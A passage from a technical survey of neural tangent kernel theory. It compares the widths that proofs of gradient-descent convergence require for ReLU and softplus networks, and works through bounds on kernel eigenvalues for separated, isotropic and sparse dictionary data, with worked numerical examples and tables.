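The separation is only one way to bound λ0. Another uses the Khatri–Rao product X*X, the n by d² matrix whose ith row lists all products of two coordinates of x_i. For an input (a, b), the row is (a², ab, ba, b²). The inner product of rows i and j is (x_i·x_j)², so the squared smallest singular value σ_min²(X*X) is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of squared inner products. In this notation, the bound used earlier for smooth activations is

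λ0 ≥ μ²σ_min²(X*X),

where μ is again the average of gφ′(g) for a standard normal g. It holds for the ReLU too, with μ² = 1/(2π).

To prove it, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi approximate the slope φ′(w·x) by a constant plus a multiple of w·x. The error of the best such approximation contributes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so they can drop it. The linear part contributes μ²(x_i·x_j) to the average product of two slopes, and the tangent kernel multiplies this by another x_i·x_j.

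As with the squared inner products earlier, the bound becomes vacuous once n exceeds d(d + 1)/2. Each row of X*X has only that many distinct entries, because the product of two coordinates doesn't depend on their order. In 10 dimensions, this happens with 56 or more data points, even if the kernel itself is well conditioned.

Products of more than two coordinates have more room. With t = x_i·x_j, the averaged ReLU kernel is a power series:

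t(π − arccos t)/(2π) = t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + 3t⁶/(80π) + …

No coefficient in the series is negative, and for every whole number q the matrix with entries (x_i·x_j)^q has no negative eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of each term is therefore a lower bound on λ0, which is how Oymak and Soltanolkotabi extend their result to higher orders. The ReLU series has no cubic term, so the next useful term after the square is the fourth power. Its coefficient is a sixth of the square's, but in 10 dimensions its matrix can have a positive smallest eigenvalue with up to 715 points, compared with 55 for the square.

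Adding up all the high orders, instead of picking one, gives a much stronger bound. When Δ includes distances to negatives, different inputs satisfy |x_i·x_j| ≤ 1 − Δ²/2, and the qth power of this is at most e^(−qΔ²/2). Once q reaches 2 log(2n)/Δ², every off-diagonal entry of an even power is at most 1/(2n), while the diagonal entries are 1. The smallest eigenvalue of each such matrix is then at least ½. The coefficients from order q onwards add up to about 0.13/√q, so

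λ0 ≥ cΔ/√log(2n),

where the constant c is about 0.04 for small Δ.

This bound contains no power of n or d. If the smallest distance is between two inputs, the two-point formula shows that λ0 is at most about Δ/(2π). The separation then determines λ0 up to a factor of order √log n, and the n² in the earlier bound is an artefact of its proof.

For example, 101 points spaced evenly around the unit circle have λ0 ≈ 0.0025. Their separation Δ, the smallest distance from any point to another point or its negative, is about 0.031. The lower bound Δ/(100n²) is therefore about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than λ0 by a factor of about 80,000. If the required width is proportional to 1/λ0⁴, using the bound in place of λ0 increases it by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁹.

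### Arbitrary data on the sphere

Most earlier quantitative bounds on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue assumed random inputs whose dimension grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the sample size. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) removed both assumptions in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*. For ReLU networks with both layers trained and inputs of length 1 in d ≥ 3 dimensions, they showed that, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order Δ²/d³ and at most of the order of the smallest distance between two inputs.

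The proof of the lower bound treats the sum over active inputs as a function of the direction of w and expands it in spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. Switching units on and off multiplies each harmonic by a known factor, which is smaller for finer harmonics. Distinguishing inputs at separation Δ requires sufficiently fine harmonics, and their factor leads to the Δ² in the bound. The upper bound comes from the closest pair of inputs.

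The power series gives a better lower bound on the averaged kernel's smallest eigenvalue, since that bound is linear in Δ. But Karhadkar and colleagues also treat finite networks, and show that a width of order Λd³/Δ², up to logarithms, is enough for the actual kernel at the random initial weights to have a smallest eigenvalue of at least order Δ²/d³. This does not guarantee that training succeeds, because the weights change after initialization.

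For deeper networks whose layers narrow towards the output, they prove a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of order Δ⁴/d³ when the first layer has width of order nd³/Δ⁴, up to logarithms. The power of Δ is higher because this proof uses the features of the first layer instead of the slopes. Their upper bound for deep networks is proportional to the depth and does not depend on the separation Δ, so the two bounds can differ greatly.

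### Why clusters are the worst case

A data set can have a large Λ without a small λ0, and vice versa. The following examples have n = 1,000 inputs in at least 1,000 dimensions, which is enough for the angle between every pair of inputs to be the same.

| Arrangement | Λ | λ0 | nΛ³/λ0⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs perpendicular | 1 | 1/2 | 1.6 × 10⁴ |
| Every pair at 60° | about 500 | 1/3 | 1.0 × 10¹³ |
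| Perpendicular, except one pair at angle 0.01 | about 2 | 0.0016 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Every pair at angle 0.01 | about 1,000 | 0.0016 | 1.5 × 10²³ |

In the second row, the inputs share a common direction, which makes Λ large, but they are still easy to tell apart. In the third row, two inputs are nearly identical, which makes λ0 small even though no direction is shared by many inputs.

A tight cluster has both problems because its inputs lie near one line through the origin, which raises Λ, and close to each other, which lowers λ0. Λ cannot exceed n, but λ0 can be arbitrarily close to zero. Exact repeats, which can occur in sparse data, make λ0 zero.

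### Starting from zero output

Changing the initial weights can lower the worst-case width as well. Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, create the hidden units in pairs. The two units of a pair start with identical random weight vectors and have output weights +1 and −1, so their contributions cancel and the network's initial output is exactly zero on every input. For ReLU networks with a trained first layer, the required width falls from Song and Yang's n⁴/λ0⁴ to

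m ≥ C·n²/λ0²,

up to logarithms. The bound on the number of training steps stays at order (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε).

The improvement depends on the size of the output weights. Du and colleagues use ±1/√m, which keeps the random initial outputs small, and each unit then moves by up to order n/(√m λ0). With output weights of ±1, the gradient for each unit is √m times as large, but the error shrinks m times as fast, so each unit moves by only up to order n/(mλ0). Each unit can move by order λ0/n without changing the kernel too much, and solving for m gives n²/λ0². As Munteanu and colleagues note, the larger output weights would not help without the pairing, because the initial outputs would grow to order √m and cancel the gain.

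Multiplying all the output weights by another factor s divides each unit's movement by s. If s is large enough and the step size is suitably small, no unit changes between active and inactive on any training input, so the kernel stays exactly constant. Width is then needed only to make the initial kernel well conditioned, which takes order (Λ/λ0) log n units by the matrix Chernoff bound. The network then fits the data as a linear model would, with the pattern of active units fixed at the start.

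Munteanu and colleagues also treat classification with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf(x))) for labels y = ±1. This loss never reaches zero, so the aim is to push it below a target ε. The width they require depends not on λ0 but on a margin γ, which measures how clearly an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime can separate the two classes when each unit's weights may move at most a fixed distance. They prove that a width of order log(n)/γ² is enough, whereas Ji and Telgarsky had earlier required log(n)/γ⁸.

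If the labels follow a simple rule, γ might not shrink as n grows, in which case a width logarithmic in n is enough. For arbitrary labels, scaling down the kernel's exact fit shows that γ is at least λ0/√(nΛ). The required width is then at most of order (nΛ/λ0²) log n, which is no larger than the requirement for the squared loss, up to logarithmic factors.

### Worst-case widths compared

The table gives the ReLU bounds in terms of n and Δ, with Λ = n and without constants or logarithms. Δ includes distances to negated data points, and the last two columns use the two lower bounds on λ0.

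| Bound | Width | λ0 ≥ Δ/(100n²) | λ0 ≥ cΔ/√log(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶/λ0⁴ | n¹⁴/Δ⁴ | n⁶/Δ⁴ |
| Song and Yang | n⁴/λ0⁴ | n¹²/Δ⁴ | n⁴/Δ⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | nΛ³/λ0⁴ | n¹²/Δ⁴ | n⁴/Δ⁴ |
| Zou and Gu | n⁸/Δ⁴ | n⁸/Δ⁴ | n⁸/Δ⁴ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | n²/λ0² | n⁶/Δ² | n²/Δ² |

With the sharper bound on λ0, the three results above Zou and Gu's require less width than theirs. Zou and Gu's advantage came from the weak estimate of λ0, not from the training arguments. The lowest entry, n²/Δ², is still larger than the width of order n that some data sets require of any two-layer ReLU network.

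### Labels that avoid the small eigenvalues

All these widths allow for the hardest possible labels. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, instead study the case where a fixed function generates the labels and the inputs are random in a fixed dimension. They average the loss over the examples, which divides the kernel by n, and prove that the smallest eigenvalue of this scaled kernel tends to zero as n grows.

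Dividing by n would by itself make the smallest eigenvalue tend to zero as n grows, because the scaled eigenvalues add up to ½ and the smallest is at most 1/(2n). But training speed depends on the scaled kernel. Its largest eigenvalue stays of constant order, so a larger step size cannot make up for the shrinking smallest eigenvalue. A convergence rate based on the smallest eigenvalue therefore tends to zero as the data set grows.

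Su and Yang avoid the smallest eigenvalue by comparing the scaled kernel with an operator on functions, which depends only on the input distribution. The operator's eigenvalues do not change with n. Suppose that the function behind the labels is a combination of eigenfunctions belonging to the first few eigenvalues, as a polynomial is when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. If κ is the smallest of these eigenvalues, the root-mean-square error after t steps is at most

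(1 − ¾κ)^t + C/√n

with high probability. A width of order n log n is enough, with constants that depend on κ and on its gap to the next eigenvalue.

The required width is inversely proportional to the square of the error the theorem tolerates, so a tolerance of 1/√n requires a width of about n. A root-mean-square error of order 1/√n still leaves a total squared error of constant order, so the theorem does not guarantee an exact fit. It also covers only about log n steps of training, because its width condition becomes stricter as training continues.

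Real labels also have small components along the difficult directions, as Arora and colleagues found for MNIST and CIFAR images. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, explain why using two inputs separated by a small angle θ. If similar inputs have similar labels, the two labels differ by at most order θ, so their component along the difficult direction, (1, −1), is also at most order θ. The square of that component is then at most order θ², and the square of the smallest eigenvalue is also of order θ².

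They found the same relationship in five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. Apart from the top few eigenvalues, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue. The squared component of the error was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue itself. Both patterns persisted during training.

Marreddy and Liu use the pattern in the errors to derive an estimate of the loss that depends on the whole spectrum. For a network trained on 1,000 images, this estimate closely followed the measured training curve, while the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue was almost flat. Their theorem still assumes a sufficiently wide network, so it explains fast training but does not lower the required width. Random labels have no such alignment, so a guarantee that covers them must still account for λ0.

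## Gaussian and spherical data

The worst-case required width is large mainly because inputs lie close together. Points drawn independently and uniformly from a high-dimensional unit sphere are far apart. Among 10,000 such points in 1,000 dimensions, even the closest pair is about 80° apart. For such data, Λ and λ0 have simple approximate formulas, so every bound becomes an explicit function of n and d.

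Inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d behave almost identically to inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. Their squared length averages 1 with a standard deviation of √(2/d), or about 0.045 for d = 1,000, and rescaling them to length 1 makes them exactly uniform on the sphere. Both distributions are isotropic, meaning they look the same in every direction.

### The top eigenvalue of isotropic data

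For any fixed direction u, the sum Σ_i (u·x_i)² averages n/d, because the squared length of each input splits evenly, on average, over d coordinates. Λ is the maximum of this sum over all directions, so it exceeds n/d, because some directions always align with the particular sample better than average.

Random matrix theory gives the size of this effect. Let G be an n by d matrix of independent standard normal numbers. Its largest singular value is the maximum of vᵀGu over all vectors u and v of length 1. A comparison inequality for Gaussian variables shows that the expected maximum is no larger than that of the simpler expression g·v + h·u, where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors with n and d coordinates. The simpler maximum is ‖g‖ + ‖h‖, or about √n + √d. Dividing by √d, so that the rows have length about 1, and squaring gives

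Λ ≈ (1 + √(n/d))².

For large n and d, this upper bound is nearly exact. It approaches n/d when n is much larger than d, and 1 when n is much smaller. Λ exceeds its smallest possible value, max(1, n/d), by the largest factor at n = d, where Λ ≈ 4 instead of 1. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use the simpler bound Λ ≤ 4n/d for n ≥ d, which fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d.

For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, the formula gives Λ ≈ 17.3. The possible values range from 10 to 10,000.

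### Why the smallest kernel eigenvalue stays constant

Two different random inputs have an inner product t of typical size 1/√d. The averaged ReLU kernel applies the power series t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + … to every inner product. Every power of t is 1 on the diagonal, where t = 1, and the higher powers are tiny off the diagonal, so their matrices are close to the identity. The matrix of squares also has off-diagonal entries that are all positive and average 1/d. This average adds one large eigenvalue, which cannot lower the smallest one, and the rest of the off-diagonal part is small as long as n is well below d².

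The coefficients of the series add up to ½, and the linear term accounts for ¼ of this. Apart from the one large eigenvalue, the averaged kernel is therefore close to

¼XXᵀ + ¼I.

When n exceeds d, XXᵀ has rank at most d, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero and λ0 ≈ ¼. When n is below d, the smallest eigenvalue is about (1 − √(n/d))², and λ0 rises towards ½ as n/d falls.

Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, proved for a broad class of activations φ that the smallest eigenvalue tends to the variance of φ′(g), where g is standard normal. Their result holds for n > d, with n growing up to d² divided by a power of log d. The slope of the ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is ¼. For softplus the variance is about 0.043.

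Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use a weaker fact, that σ_min(X*X) stays above a constant with high probability while n ≤ cd². Combined with λ0 ≥ μ²σ_min²(X*X), this gives a lower bound on λ0 of constant order. The bound is barely weaker for softplus, where μ² is also about 0.043, but for the ReLU it is at most 0.16 instead of 0.25.

### Samples that grow like a power of the dimension

The matrix of squared inner products is singular once n exceeds about d²/2. More generally, the matrix of qth powers becomes singular once n exceeds about d^q/q!, but at that sample size the matrices of much higher powers are still close to the identity.

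Montanari and Zhong show that when n is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), only the terms of order above ℓ contribute to the limit of the smallest eigenvalue, which is the sum of their coefficients. The series for both the ReLU and softplus have no cubic term, so the limit does not change when n passes d³.

| Sample size | λ0 for ReLU | λ0 for softplus |
|---|---|---|
| much smaller than d | 0.50 | 0.29 |
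| between d and d² | 0.25 | 0.043 |
| between d² and d⁴ | 0.091 | 0.0007 |

So λ0 has constant order when the sample size grows as any fixed power of d, but the constants differ greatly. Increasing the sample size past d² multiplies the factor 1/λ0⁴ in the ReLU bound by about 57, and the factor 1/λ0² in the softplus bound by about 4,000. The increase is larger for softplus because its slope is almost linear over the typical range of inputs, so the coefficients of the higher powers are small. For the ReLU, the sum of the remaining coefficients shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ℓ.

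The quantity σ_min(X^{*t}) in the bound of Song and colleagues, with n roughly d^t, is likewise of constant order on random data.

The separation Δ gives a cruder check on λ0. Random points stay far apart as long as log n is small compared with d, so the lower bound cΔ/√log(2n) for the ReLU kernel rules out a collapse of λ0 at any sample size polynomial in d. General bounds for spherical data can be very loose here. For d = 1,000, the lower bound of Karhadkar and colleagues, which is of order Δ²/d³ up to logarithmic factors, is about 10⁻⁹, while the true eigenvalue is above 0.2 when n = 10,000.

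### The two corollaries of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state their results for random data as Corollaries 2.2 and 2.4. Both assume that the n inputs are independent and uniform on the unit sphere, that d ≤ n ≤ cd², and that gradient descent trains only the hidden weights. Below, f(W_τ) is the vector of outputs after τ steps, and c, C, c₁, c₂, c₃, γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numerical constants.

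**Corollary 2.2 (softplus).** Let the step size be n/(2B²‖y‖²Λ), where B = 1 for softplus. If

√(md) ≥ Cn,

then with probability at least 1 − 2/n − e^(−d/4) − n·e^(−γ₁√n) − (2n + 1)e^(−γ₂d), every step τ satisfies

‖f(W_τ) − y‖ ≤ 3(1 − c₁d/n)^τ ‖y‖

and

‖W_τ − W₀‖ + c₂(√n/‖y‖)·‖f(W_τ) − y‖ ≤ c₃√n.

**Corollary 2.4 (ReLU).** Let the step size be n/(‖y‖²Λ). If

√(md) ≥ Cn²/d,

then both inequalities hold with probability at least 1 − 2/n − e^(−d) − n·e^(−γ₁√n) − (2n + 1)e^(−γ₂d).

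The step size in Corollary 2.4 is three times the maximum allowed by the general ReLU theorem that the corollary follows from, so its denominator is probably missing a factor of 3.

Squaring the two conditions gives widths of order n²/d for softplus and n⁴/d³ for the ReLU. Up to constants, the ReLU width is (n/d)² times the softplus width, so the two are equal at n = d and differ by a factor of 100 at n = 10d. Both cases take on the order of (n/d) log(1/ε) training steps. The probabilities are over both the random inputs and the random weights.

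The corollaries do not cover n < d, but the general theorems do. In this case, Λ lies between about 1 and 4 and λ0 is bounded below by a constant. Both activations therefore need a width of order n, and the number of steps depends on neither n nor d. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that neural networks do not typically operate in this range.

### What isotropy saves

The following table substitutes Λ = n and Λ ≈ n/d into four of the earlier bounds, with λ0 fixed and constants and logarithms omitted. The last two columns use n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, with the more accurate Λ ≈ 17.3 instead of n/d = 10 for isotropic data.

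| Training and activation | Width | Λ = n | Λ ≈ n/d | Example, Λ = n | Example, Λ ≈ 17.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers, smooth | √n·Λ | n^(3/2) | n^(3/2)/d | 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10³ |
| First layer, smooth | nΛ | n² | n²/d | 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁵ |
| First layer, ReLU | nΛ³ | n⁴ | n⁴/d³ | 10¹⁶ | 5.2 × 10⁷ |
| First layer, ReLU, adding up changed kernel entries | n⁵Λ | n⁶ | n⁶/d | 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

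Each power of Λ in a bound reduces the bound by a factor of about d. The ReLU bound of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi has three powers, so it shrinks the most, while the switch-counting bound of Nguyen and colleagues has one. In the example, the gap between them therefore widens from a factor of 10⁸ to about 3 × 10¹³.

The proof by Song and colleagues needs at least n = 10,000 hidden units, so the 1,700 in the top row are too few. For labels of size 1, their bound becomes n√Λ, or about 42,000.

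The comparison at fixed λ0 is realistic because Λ can rise a great deal while λ0 hardly changes. Suppose we append a constant coordinate of 1 to every random input, to act as a bias, and rescale the result to length 1. Half of each input's squared length then lies in one common direction, so Λ rises from 17 to about 5,000, while the ReLU's λ0 falls by only about half. This raises nΛ³ to about 10¹⁵, which removes most of the advantage of isotropic data.

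### What the missing constants hide

Replacing Λ ≈ 17.3 by n/d = 10 changes the ReLU width by a factor of 5, because the width depends on the cube of Λ. The eigenvalue λ0 matters more. At n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, it has not quite reached its limit. The squared inner products come from about 500,000 distinct products of coordinates, and the normalized Gram matrix of a random 10,000 × 500,000 matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of about (1 − √(10,000/500,000))² ≈ 0.74 instead of 1. This puts λ0 at about 0.21 for the ReLU and 0.03 for softplus.

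Dividing by λ0⁴ raises the ReLU width from 52 million to about 27 billion, and dividing by λ0² raises the softplus width from 170,000 to about 170 million. The numerical constants in the proofs increase both widths further. For softplus, the constant of about 9,200 found earlier brings the requirement to more than a trillion hidden units. For the ReLU, the constants in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's estimate of the switches, carried through the proof, contribute a factor of more than two billion, for a total above 10¹⁹. Together, the λ0 factors and numerical constants raise the ratio of the ReLU width to the softplus width from about 300 to tens of millions.

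The table shows how the bounds grow, but its entries cannot be relied on as actual widths. The constants are the same for every isotropic data set, so they do not affect how a bound changes when n and d grow together.

### When a finite network's kernel is well conditioned

So far λ0 has referred to the kernel averaged over random weights. Montanari and Zhong also treat the actual kernel of a network with m hidden units at its initial weights. They prove that its smallest eigenvalue has the same limit as soon as

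md ≥ n·(log(md))^C

for some constant C. Up to the logarithms, this matches the minimum of md ≥ n for an invertible kernel. They also tested random data in 20 dimensions with ReLU networks, and the kernel became invertible very abruptly as md passed n.

The matrix Chernoff bound used in the proof for smooth activations comes close to this condition. It requires a constant times (Λ/λ0) log n hidden units, which for isotropic data with n ≥ d means md of order n log n, and it guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue of the actual kernel is at least half that of the averaged kernel. Montanari and Zhong obtain the exact limit and show that all the eigenvalues of the actual kernel simultaneously match those of the averaged kernel to within a relative error of order √(n/(md)), up to logarithms.

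Their work also explains how the constant λ0 affects the network. For n between d and d², the kernel is a linear part plus a multiple of the identity. If the linearised network fits the training labels exactly, its predictions on new inputs are nearly those of linear regression with a ridge penalty, which keeps the coefficients small. The identity part lets the network store each training label separately but adds almost nothing to predictions on new inputs. Fast convergence on isotropic data therefore does not mean the network has learned a complicated rule.

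Montanari and Zhong also give a condition for training to succeed. For activations with a bounded second derivative, they adapt an earlier theorem to networks whose hidden units start in cancelling pairs, with output weights of ±α/√m. Besides the condition on md above, gradient flow needs

α ≥ C·√(n²/(md)).

At the ordinary scale α = 1, this again means md ≥ Cn², as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require. A larger α allows a smaller network, as larger output weights do in the result of Munteanu and colleagues. With a large enough α, md need only be of order n, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, ignoring constants, the condition requires 100,000 hidden units at α = 1 but only 100 at α ≈ 32. Montanari and Zhong suspect that the stronger condition at α = 1 is an artefact of the proof.

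### A smaller width for ReLU networks with both layers trained

Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, analysed gradient descent on both layers of a ReLU network with uniform random inputs on the sphere. The hidden weights start as standard normal numbers and the output weights as ±1, or as similar random numbers. The labels may be chosen by an adversary who has seen both the data and the initial weights, provided that they have the same order of size as the network's outputs. (A negligible set of label vectors is excluded, because they could place a unit exactly at the ReLU's corner.) Up to logarithms, the theorem requires a width of

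max(n, n⁴/d⁴)

when both layers have the same learning rate, and also when only the first layer trains.

This improves on n⁴/d³ by a factor of d once n exceeds d^(4/3). The example is exactly at that threshold, where n and n⁴/d⁴ are both 10,000 and n⁴/d³ is 10⁷. These figures are only orders of growth. Razborov's notation omits arbitrary powers of log(dm), so the theorem does not give a sufficient width for any particular n and d.

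The saving comes from tracking the inputs for which each unit switches. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi bound the effect of the switches by Λ times the largest share of units that switch for any one input. The factor Λ allows for units that switch for all n inputs at once. If a unit switches for only k inputs, the top eigenvalue of those k inputs can replace Λ. For random data, this eigenvalue is of order 1 + k/d, up to logarithmic factors, for every subset of k inputs.

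To bound k, count the switches over all inputs together. The hidden weights travel a total distance of order √n, so the squared changes of all the products w_r·x_i add up to at most Λn, or about n²/d. Switching a share p of all mn pairs of a unit and an input takes squared changes of at least order mnp³, by the same count as for a single input. Hence

p ≤ C·(n/(dm))^(1/3).

The average unit switches for pn inputs, which is fewer than d when m exceeds a constant multiple of n⁴/d⁴. The factor 1 + k/d is then bounded by a constant for a typical unit. Some units may switch for many more inputs, so Razborov also proves that the first-layer kernel stays well conditioned after any small set of units is removed. The separate condition that m exceed n prevents the switches from concentrating on a small group of inputs.

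If the output weights learn faster than the hidden weights by a factor well above 1 + n/d, they do most of the fitting, as in the network of Song and colleagues. The theorem then requires only a width of order n, up to logarithmic factors.

Different learning rates can also represent different scales of the initial weights. Razborov uses this to analyse LeCun's initialisation and states a required width of max(n, n²/d), whereas Quynh Nguyen's earlier theorem for that case requires max(nd, n²). His calculation assumes that the output weights learn m/n times as fast as the hidden weights. But LeCun's standard deviations are 1/√d and 1/√m, and rescaling them to 1 gives a ratio of m/d. With this ratio, his theorem requires a width of only order n when n ≥ d, again up to logarithms.

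For random inputs in high enough dimension, the order log n guarantee of Dana and colleagues from 2025 goes lower still.

### Razborov's experiments outside the kernel regime

Razborov trained the first layer of ReLU networks on random inputs in 100 dimensions, mostly with Gaussian labels. In the main series, the width and the sample size each ranged from 100 to 1,000, with ten runs for each combination. Every run reduced the length of the error vector below 0.001, although some of the larger networks needed a smaller learning rate.

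He then kept the width at 100, which gives 10,000 trainable weights, and increased the sample size to 5,000. All of these runs converged too. The table shows averages, except for the last row, which shows a single run. The third column gives the share of unit-input pairs that switched at least once. The fourth gives the smallest eigenvalue of the first-layer kernel after training, as a fraction of its initial value.

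| Width | Sample size | Pairs that switched | Eigenvalue kept | Distance moved by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8% | 0.91 | 69 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 23% | 0.73 | 79 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 34% | 0.56 | 189 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 42% | 0.36 | 361 |

In the last run, the weights moved more than three times the length of the initial weight vector, which is about 100 for a network with 100 hidden units. This is far outside the kernel regime, yet the smallest eigenvalue was still more than a third of its initial value. For n = 5,000 and d = 100, the theorem's width of n⁴/d⁴ is about 6 million hidden units, while Razborov used 100. He concludes that the theory has considerable room for improvement, possibly almost down to the parameter count.

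The loosest step is probably the bound on how far the weights move and how much that changes the kernel. The measured share of switched pairs was also lower than the formula (n/(dm))^(1/3) gives. For n = 1,000, the measured share was 23% at width 100 and 8% at width 1,000, while the formula without its constant gives 46% and 22%.

Razborov found that labels were much harder to fit when they placed the entire initial error on a single input. A network of width 100 still fitted 1,000 inputs in 19 of 20 runs, but with 2,000 inputs all ten runs stopped early, even at a tenth of the learning rate. His program stopped a run as soon as the error rose from one step to the next, so training might have succeeded if it had continued. Labels that put the initial error along the kernel's weakest eigenvector made no significant difference in the few runs he tried.

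## Sparse dictionary data and uneven spectra

Few real data sets are isotropic. A common model for images, sound and text builds each input from a few recurring patterns, such as short edges at particular places in an image. The patterns are known as atoms and the whole collection as a dictionary. In a formula,

x = Ac,

where the p columns of the d by p matrix A are the atoms, each of length 1, and c is a list of p coefficients, the code. Only s of the coefficients are non-zero. They sit at random positions, and each has size 1/√s. If the atoms are mutually perpendicular, every input has length exactly 1.

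Nguyen and colleagues say that the width they require can fall to about d for sparse dictionary data, as it can for Gaussian data. This applies to only one step of their proof, which needs a width of order Λ²d log(nd/δ)/λ0² for an autoencoder's kernel to be close to its average at the random initial weights. Since Λ is at least n/d, this width can be as low as d only if n is at most of order d. For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, Λ²d is at least 100,000. Their guarantee that training the encoder succeeds still requires n⁵d⁴Λ/λ0⁴ hidden units.

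They do not derive Λ or λ0 for dictionary data, so the values of Λ, λ0 and effective rank below are new calculations from the definitions, not published results.

### Coefficients with random signs

Suppose each non-zero coefficient is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. A coefficient is non-zero with probability s/p, and its square is then 1/s, so c_i² averages 1/p. The product of two different coefficients averages zero because of the random signs. The average of ccᵀ is therefore I/p, and the inputs have mean zero and covariance

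Σ = AAᵀ/p.

For n independent inputs, XᵀX has expected value nΣ. When n is large compared with d log d, a matrix Chernoff bound implies that Λ is within a constant factor of n‖Σ‖, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ.

How large ‖Σ‖ is depends on the dictionary. Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning with random initialization*, study how to recover the atoms from samples. They note that earlier work on this problem required the spectral norm of A to be at most C√(p/d). Under this condition the dictionary is well conditioned, and

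Λ ≈ n‖A‖²/p ≤ C²n/d.

This is the same order as for Gaussian data, and it does not depend on the sparsity s. With d perpendicular atoms, Σ is exactly I/d. With 4,000 random atoms in 1,000 dimensions, ‖A‖² is about (1 + √4)² = 9, so Λ is about 2.25n/d.

Chatterji and Bartlett replace the condition on the spectral norm with a limit on the largest entry of A, which lets the norm grow with the dimension. They also assume that the atoms are incoherent, meaning that no two have an inner product larger than μ/√d in absolute value. Incoherence alone doesn't keep Λ near n/d. For example, if 999 atoms in 1,000 dimensions have an inner product of 1/√d ≈ 0.03 between every pair, they are almost perpendicular, but their small common component adds up. For n = 10,000, it raises Λ from about 10 to about 330, which increases the ReLU bound nΛ³ by a factor of more than 30,000.

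### Non-negative coefficients

In many applications a pattern is either present or absent, and it cannot be present in a negative amount. Let the atoms be perpendicular, with p = d, and let all s non-zero coefficients equal +1/√s. Two different coefficients are both non-zero with probability s(s − 1)/(d(d − 1)), so their product now averages (s − 1)/(d(d − 1)) instead of zero. Written in the basis of the atoms, the average of xxᵀ is

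- 1/d on the diagonal,
- (s − 1)/(d(d − 1)) everywhere else.

Its top eigenvector gives every atom the same weight, and the top eigenvalue is

1/d + (d − 1) × (s − 1)/(d(d − 1)) = s/d.

Hence Λ ≈ ns/d, which is s times the value for random signs. A direct calculation also shows this. Let u be the sum of all the atoms, divided by √d to give it length 1. Every input x_i contains exactly s atoms with coefficient 1/√s, so u·x_i = √(s/d) and Σ_i (u·x_i)² is exactly ns/d. For a well-conditioned dictionary whose atoms are not perpendicular, a similar calculation gives at most order ns/d.

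The effect on the width bounds depends on the power of Λ. The table uses n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and s = 10, and omits constants, logarithms and λ0.

| Bound | Random signs, Λ ≈ n/d = 10 | Non-negative, Λ ≈ ns/d = 100 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| nΛ, softplus | 10⁵ | 10⁶ | s |
| nΛ³, ReLU | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ | s³ |
| n⁵Λ, ReLU, adding up changed kernel entries | 10²¹ | 10²² | s |

The first column is somewhat too optimistic at this sample size, because n is only 1.4 times d log d. The Gaussian formula (1 + √(n/d))² gives Λ ≈ 17, which should also be a good approximation for random-sign codes. In the non-negative case the fluctuations hardly matter, since one direction dominates. nΛ³ therefore grows by a factor of about 200 instead of 1,000.

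The signs have much less influence on λ0. Two codes that each use 10 of 1,000 atoms have 0.1 atoms in common on average, and the closest pair among 10,000 inputs has four or five in common, so inner products between different inputs are at most about 0.5 in absolute value. In the power series for the ReLU kernel, every term beyond the first is an even power, so it is the same whether the inner product is positive or negative. In the matrix of fourth powers, the off-diagonal entries in a row typically add up to about 0.16, compared with 1 on the diagonal, and the matrices of higher powers are even closer to the identity. Summing the terms from the fourth power onwards gives a λ0 of at least about 0.08 for both kinds of code. For isotropic data with the same n and d, λ0 is about 0.21.

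### Repeated points

With very sparse codes, Λ can be small while λ0 is zero, because λ0 is zero whenever two inputs are identical. With p = d = 1,000 perpendicular atoms, random signs and s = 2, there are 499,500 ways to choose two atoms and four ways to choose their signs, so only 1,998,000 different inputs exist. A sample of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs of inputs, and each pair is identical with probability 1/1,998,000. On average about 25 pairs are identical, and the chance that none is identical is about e⁻²⁵.

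Λ is still of order n/d, since its derivation for random signs didn't depend on s. But exact repeats make both λ0 and the separation Δ zero. Every bound with λ0 or Δ in the denominator then becomes infinite, so those theorems don't guarantee that training succeeds at any width.

Whether training can succeed depends on the labels. With random labels ±1, about half of the 25 pairs of equal inputs get conflicting labels, and even the best network has a loss of 1 on each conflicting pair. In an autoencoder, the label is the input itself, so equal inputs always have equal labels. The autoencoder's task is therefore consistent even though this sample violates λ0 > 0, which is among the data assumptions that Nguyen and colleagues describe as relatively mild compared with assuming a dictionary model.

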